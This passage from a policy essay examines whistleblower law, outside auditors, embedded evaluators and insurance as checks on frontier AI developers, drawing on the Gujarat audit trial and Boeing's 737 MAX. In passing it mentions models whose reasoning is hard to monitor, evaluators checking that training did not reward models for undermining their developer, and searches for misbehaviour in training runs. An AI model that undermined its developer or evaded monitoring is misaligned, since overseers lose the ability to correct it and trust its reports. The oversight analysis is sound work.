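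The company can't lawfully punish the tester for telling a manager or the attorney general about the danger, but it probably can if they send the test results to METR without permission. An engineer on the product team who noticed the same danger might have no protection under SB 53, because assessing such risks isn't part of their job.

The law's definition also excludes some kinds of harm. It would not cover a model whose bad medical advice killed 500 people one at a time, because the deaths would far exceed the threshold of 50 but would not happen in a single incident. Zoë Hitzig's warning about advertising in ChatGPT would also fall outside the definition.

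In New York, the same tester would only have to show that the danger was substantial and specific, not that it was catastrophic. In the EU, the tester would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken the AI Act. That may be easier than it sounds, because the act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Releasing a model with safeguards that are too weak could breach that duty, even if the company considers the release lawful.

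Protecting an employee from punishment doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop the release. To stop it, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the company was breaking a law. According to the Los Angeles Times, Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies partly on public nuisance law, which long predates AI. If he wins, the state could have more grounds to act when an employee warns about a release that seems lawful. But a case can take years, and a dismissed employee's shares normally stop vesting immediately.

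### What the companies promise

A company can protect more people than the law requires. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The same month, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns.

The Future of Life Institute compared developers' policies in the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. The institute collected public documents and sent companies a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators. OpenAI was the only one that had published its full whistleblowing policy. The index shows how open companies were better than it shows how they treated dissenters, because a company could ignore its published policy or have a good one it hadn't published. It also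 predates California's requirement for an anonymous channel.

Publishing a policy isn't enough. OpenAI had the most transparent policy in the index, but 15 months later three of its safety staff accused it of retaliation. Even a channel that protects employees who raise concerns may not make anyone act on them. Constantin reports that House Democrats, citing the New York Times, claimed two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

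### The case for keeping secrets

Companies have good reasons to limit what their staff tell outsiders. A description of a flaw in a model's safeguards could help criminals exploit it before the company fixes it. Details of a model's design could help competitors or foreign governments catch up. That would be bad for profit, and also for safety if the world is better off when careful companies lead. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR but withholds model designs, because it thinks they are especially likely to leak.

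Confidentiality can also help dissenters. An engineer who expects colleagues to forward a message to a reporter may not write down a half-formed worry, even though such worries are the first sign of many dangers. OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the company's work depends on "a high degree of trust". The Right to Warn signatories also accepted that trade secrets need protection.

But in the dispute at OpenAI, the trade secret and the safety concern were closely linked. A design that makes a model more powerful and its reasoning harder to read is commercially valuable, and is also what an outside safety researcher most needs to know about. A company can protect most of the secret by letting staff say only that a design makes a model harder to monitor, not how it works. Balesni says he did something like this when he removed company secrets from his proposal. A regulator with a duty of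 confidentiality could receive the full details, which is a good reason to strengthen reporting to regulators before protecting disclosures to private groups.

Staff also need to know in advance what they may say. Anthropic has given its employees a default by telling them to share information with METR, apart from certain categories. OpenAI has set tighter limits for Apollo Research, one of the four organisations it admitted in November. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

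Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo may still say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These rules reduce the risk of leaks and false rumours, but they also mean that an employee outside the approved group can't discuss a concern with Apollo in any depth unless OpenAI knows about it.

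## Are outside assessors less biased?

Using outside assessors could reduce any bias that staff have towards their employer, but assessors also have a reason to please the developer if it chooses and pays them.

### What a full audit would involve

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the fullest case for independent checks. Miles Brundage was a policy adviser at OpenAI until October 2024. He then founded AVERI, a think tank that campaigns for audits of AI developers but doesn't plan to carry them out, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. Brundage and his co-authors think that publishing more information isn't enough, because some details have to stay secret and others make sense only to experts. They want auditors to study the confidential material and publish their conclusions, as accountants do.

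Some advocates of outside audits want them to cover the whole company. An auditor could correctly find that a developer's best-known product is well protected but miss an unreleased model that staff use with fewer safeguards. A correct finding can also go out of date within days if the developer loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit.

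| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks or a few months with one system, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months, with test logs, records of decisions and staff interviews | Carelessness and selective reporting of good results | $1 million or more |
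| 3, high | Several years, with full access to the models and the right to examine anything | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Permanent access for several separate teams, with surprise inspections | Determined and well-funded deception | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they thought only the first level was achievable immediately, and wanted the leading developers to reach the second soon. When METR reviewed Anthropic's staff survey, it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, whereas an auditor at the second level could have interviewed the staff.

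A lead auditor would own no shares in the developer, and everyone else on the audit would disclose any they owned. Anyone moving between a developer and an audit firm would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The auditor's pay couldn't depend on the result, and no single client could provide too much of an audit firm's income. Other industries often set that limit at 10% or 15%. An audit firm that worked only for five equally large AI developers would get 20% of its income from each, so Brundage and his colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

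The rules on shares are also awkward, because many of the people who understand these models have worked for a developer and own shares in it. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessment of the most advanced AI. It therefore proposes letting recent employees of a developer answer narrow technical questions under a lead auditor with no such ties.

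Some of the paper's authors would benefit from its advice. They include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which assess models, and of the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that has donated to AVERI. The biggest gap in the plan is who should pay for audits, which the paper openly leaves unresolved. It warns that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they judge may end up approving everything, and it calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

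### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay outside assessors comes from audits of factories' chimney emissions and waste water in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state began requiring many polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measured the factory's pollution and reported it to the state regulator, but the factory chose the auditor and paid the fee.

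The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Together with the regulator, they randomly divided 473 factories into two groups for two years. One group went on hiring its own auditors. For the other group, the researchers made several changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
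- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

The researchers also repeated measurements at factories in the first group, without warning the auditors, to check the ordinary reports. Auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their chimney smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

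Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met a pollution limit. The factories then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest relative to the differences between factories. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its heaviest penalties for them.

Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the factory hadn't hired them. So the old system failed partly because it gave auditors a reason to be dishonest, not only because factories picked dishonest auditors.

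Because the researchers made the changes together, their results don't show how well each would work alone. A government that copied the random assignment but not the repeat measurements might benefit much less. Gujarat made random assignment part of its audit rules in 2015.

The trial is also a limited guide to AI. An auditor who records a legal reading at a factory far over the limit is probably lying, and repeat measurements can catch a lie. AI assessors may sincerely misjudge unclear evidence, and advisers in laboratory studies favoured their clients even on a fixed fee. A second team could repeat some of the first team's hacking tests, but no measurement could settle a disagreement about whether a model's overall risk was "very low".

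Random assignment is also harder with so few assessors. SecureBio specialises in biological risks and METR in what AI agents can do by themselves, so choosing between them at random would make little sense. A regulator could still choose the assessor for each subject and replace that assessor every few years.

### Boeing's own inspectors

A regulator can also rely on the company's own employees. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, lets some of Boeing's engineers approve parts of new aircraft on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers, and they reported to it, but from 2009 Boeing selected and managed them.

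The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. The plane had software that could push its nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Boeing had made this software more powerful during development, and important FAA officials didn't know about the final version. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of safety concerns and not passed them on. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion.

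A single aircraft is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became far safer. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Congress kept the system but restored the FAA's power to approve the people Boeing chose to do the work. AI developers have more freedom than Boeing had, because no American regulator has to certify a model before its release.

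### An assessor that takes no money

METR seems to avoid the problem seen in Gujarat, because it takes no payment for its assessments and relies on donations. But developers give it access to their models and free use of them for its research, and a developer can decline to invite it back.

METR has acknowledged that this affects its work. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes how METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the records, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set only on the last visit. After OpenAI commented on the draft, the two groups changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. OpenAI also removed non-public information.

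The two organisations stood by their findings, but they said that some of their drafting and editing choices reflected a worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. That worry is public-spirited, since outsiders would learn less if they weren't invited. An auditor in Gujarat who wanted to be hired again had a selfish version of it, and either version could lead to a gentler report.

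Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers "No". METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw. He also considers METR too small, and points out that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR.

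His last point is hard to answer, but his first is weaker because METR has repeatedly published criticisms that Anthropic wouldn't have chosen. Still, METR has accepted every overall risk rating it has checked. Anthropic may have been right each time, or METR may be harsher about Anthropic's reasoning than about its ratings.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could already commission reviews without going through the company's managers. Its trustees reportedly have no financial stake in Anthropic, and it had the power to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report. The Trust hadn't used that power when Mowshowitz examined the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and he thought it should next time. METR later reviewed the section on automated research, and SecureBio began work on the chapter about chemical and biological weapons, but both had agreed their terms with Anthropic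 itself.

### Embedded evaluators

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed slowing AI development in three steps. First, each leading developer would give a team of outsiders permanent access much like an employee's. Next, the developers would coordinate how fast they advanced. Finally, countries would cooperate on the same problem. The first step supports the other two, because a company is unlikely to keep to a slowdown if it can't tell whether its rivals are cheating.

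These "embedded evaluators" would check whether a company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who test only the finished model start too late. The problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so a test just before release couldn't have caught it. Apollo's argument is sound, even though it hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself.

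Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but Anthropic can choose and dismiss its evaluators, which a bank can't do with its supervisors. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly, and that the two companies had run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators had asked that nobody in this role have other significant business with the developer. They also asked for control over findings and protection from retaliation.

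The hardest negotiations were about publication. Amodei had promised evaluators the right to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. The developers and evaluators also discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

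Three days later, Anthropic's position had reportedly softened. On 15 October it announced its terms for METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined details. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed.

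Anthropic gives newer evaluators less access. Those in the lowest of its three tiers, such as SecureBio, need its approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But an evaluator in the lowest tier depends on Anthropic for promotion to a tier where it can publish freely, so a small organisation that wants promotion has a reason to soften any criticism in its first report.

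METR's first big report under these terms shows how much the right to remove details can matter. In its spring report on four developers, METR could say that, apart from any exceptions it noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. In November Anthropic removed much more, and METR printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing but still have to trust METR's judgement of it.

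OpenAI acted later than Anthropic and offered less. Sam Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment, but the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November don't provide employee-level access, according to Mowshowitz. They do cover important questions. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to check four claims, including that training didn't reward models for undermining their developer and that staff could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will set its own priorities within it. Transluce, a non-profit research group, is the third assessor.

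The fourth, Goodfire, will study what happens inside OpenAI's models as they train. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. Goodfire could still find real faults and make the models safer, but the public should rely on its work less than on an independent audit.

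### Who selects, who pays and who can dismiss

Companies agreed to all this voluntarily and can withdraw. A law could make outside assessment compulsory, but Gujarat's original system was compulsory too, and who controls the assessor matters more.

| Arrangement | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Who can dismiss the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's reformed audits | The regulator, at random | A central fund | The regulator |
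| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, if METR agrees | METR's donors | Anthropic |
| White House accord | The developer | Unspecified | Unspecified, so in practice the developer |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Unspecified, but the developer must provide free access | The developer, which may then need a replacement |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (a bill) | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The developer, by switching to another; the government, by withdrawing a licence |
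| Connecticut pilot | The developer, from up to five approved bodies | The developer | The developer or the state |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of the premium | The insurer, though the developer can change insurers |

The White House accord of September 2026 is the weakest of these. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports, but it is voluntary and doesn't specify how a review should work. The EU code goes further by requiring developers that sign it to arrange independent evaluations if they can find someone qualified. Following the code also helps them show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers hadn't signed when Brundage and colleagues published their paper. California's SB 53 requires large developers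 to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but doesn't require an audit.

Several American proposals would rely on private bodies that a government licenses and developers hire. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the main ones. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire such a body to audit how they manage risk. California's SB 813, as drafted, would protect developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a body accredited by the state's attorney general. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which certification helps a developer in court without fully protecting it.

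Supporters of private assessment argue that private experts understand AI better than officials do, and that competition keeps their methods up to date. Competition can also reward leniency, even among honest assessors. Suppose five licensed bodies would reject 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of new models. If developers chose among them at random, the average rejection rate would be 30%. If every developer hired the most lenient, the rate would fall to 10% without any assessor changing its standards. The other four would lose their customers and have to become more lenient or close.

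The government could prevent this by withdrawing the licence of any body that approved too much. To identify such a body, it would need someone to repeat part of the assessors' work, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

AI Frontiers prefers requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a danger may have to pay for the damage, so it wants an accurate assessment more than a flattering one. A developer could look for a careless insurer with low prices, but that insurer would lose money when the claims arrived. This is an advantage over an auditor who keeps the fee whether or not the model is safe.

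It works less well for the largest disasters, because insurers limit what they will pay. Suppose a policy covers up to $10 billion, and a model has a 5% chance of causing a break-in that does $1 billion of damage and a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that does $50 trillion.

| | Expected loss to the insurer | Expected loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | $50 million | $50 million |
| Catastrophe | $10 million | $50 billion |

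The insurer has five times as much reason to investigate the break-in, even though the catastrophe would cost the public 1,000 times as much. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and there have been none for an AI catastrophe. Compulsory insurance could therefore improve checks on hacking and fraud, but someone else would have to deal with the worst risks.

For those risks, Gujarat's method of payment is a better model. If five developers each paid $5 million a year into a common fund, a regulator would have $25 million to hire assessors. Anthropic earns $5 million in about 40 minutes at its third-quarter rate. Raising the money would be easier than finding enough qualified people and persuading developers to show their secrets to someone they didn't choose. The regulator could appoint assessors for a fixed term that the developer couldn't cut short, but let the developer object to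 an assessor with a conflict of interest, such as shares in a rival.
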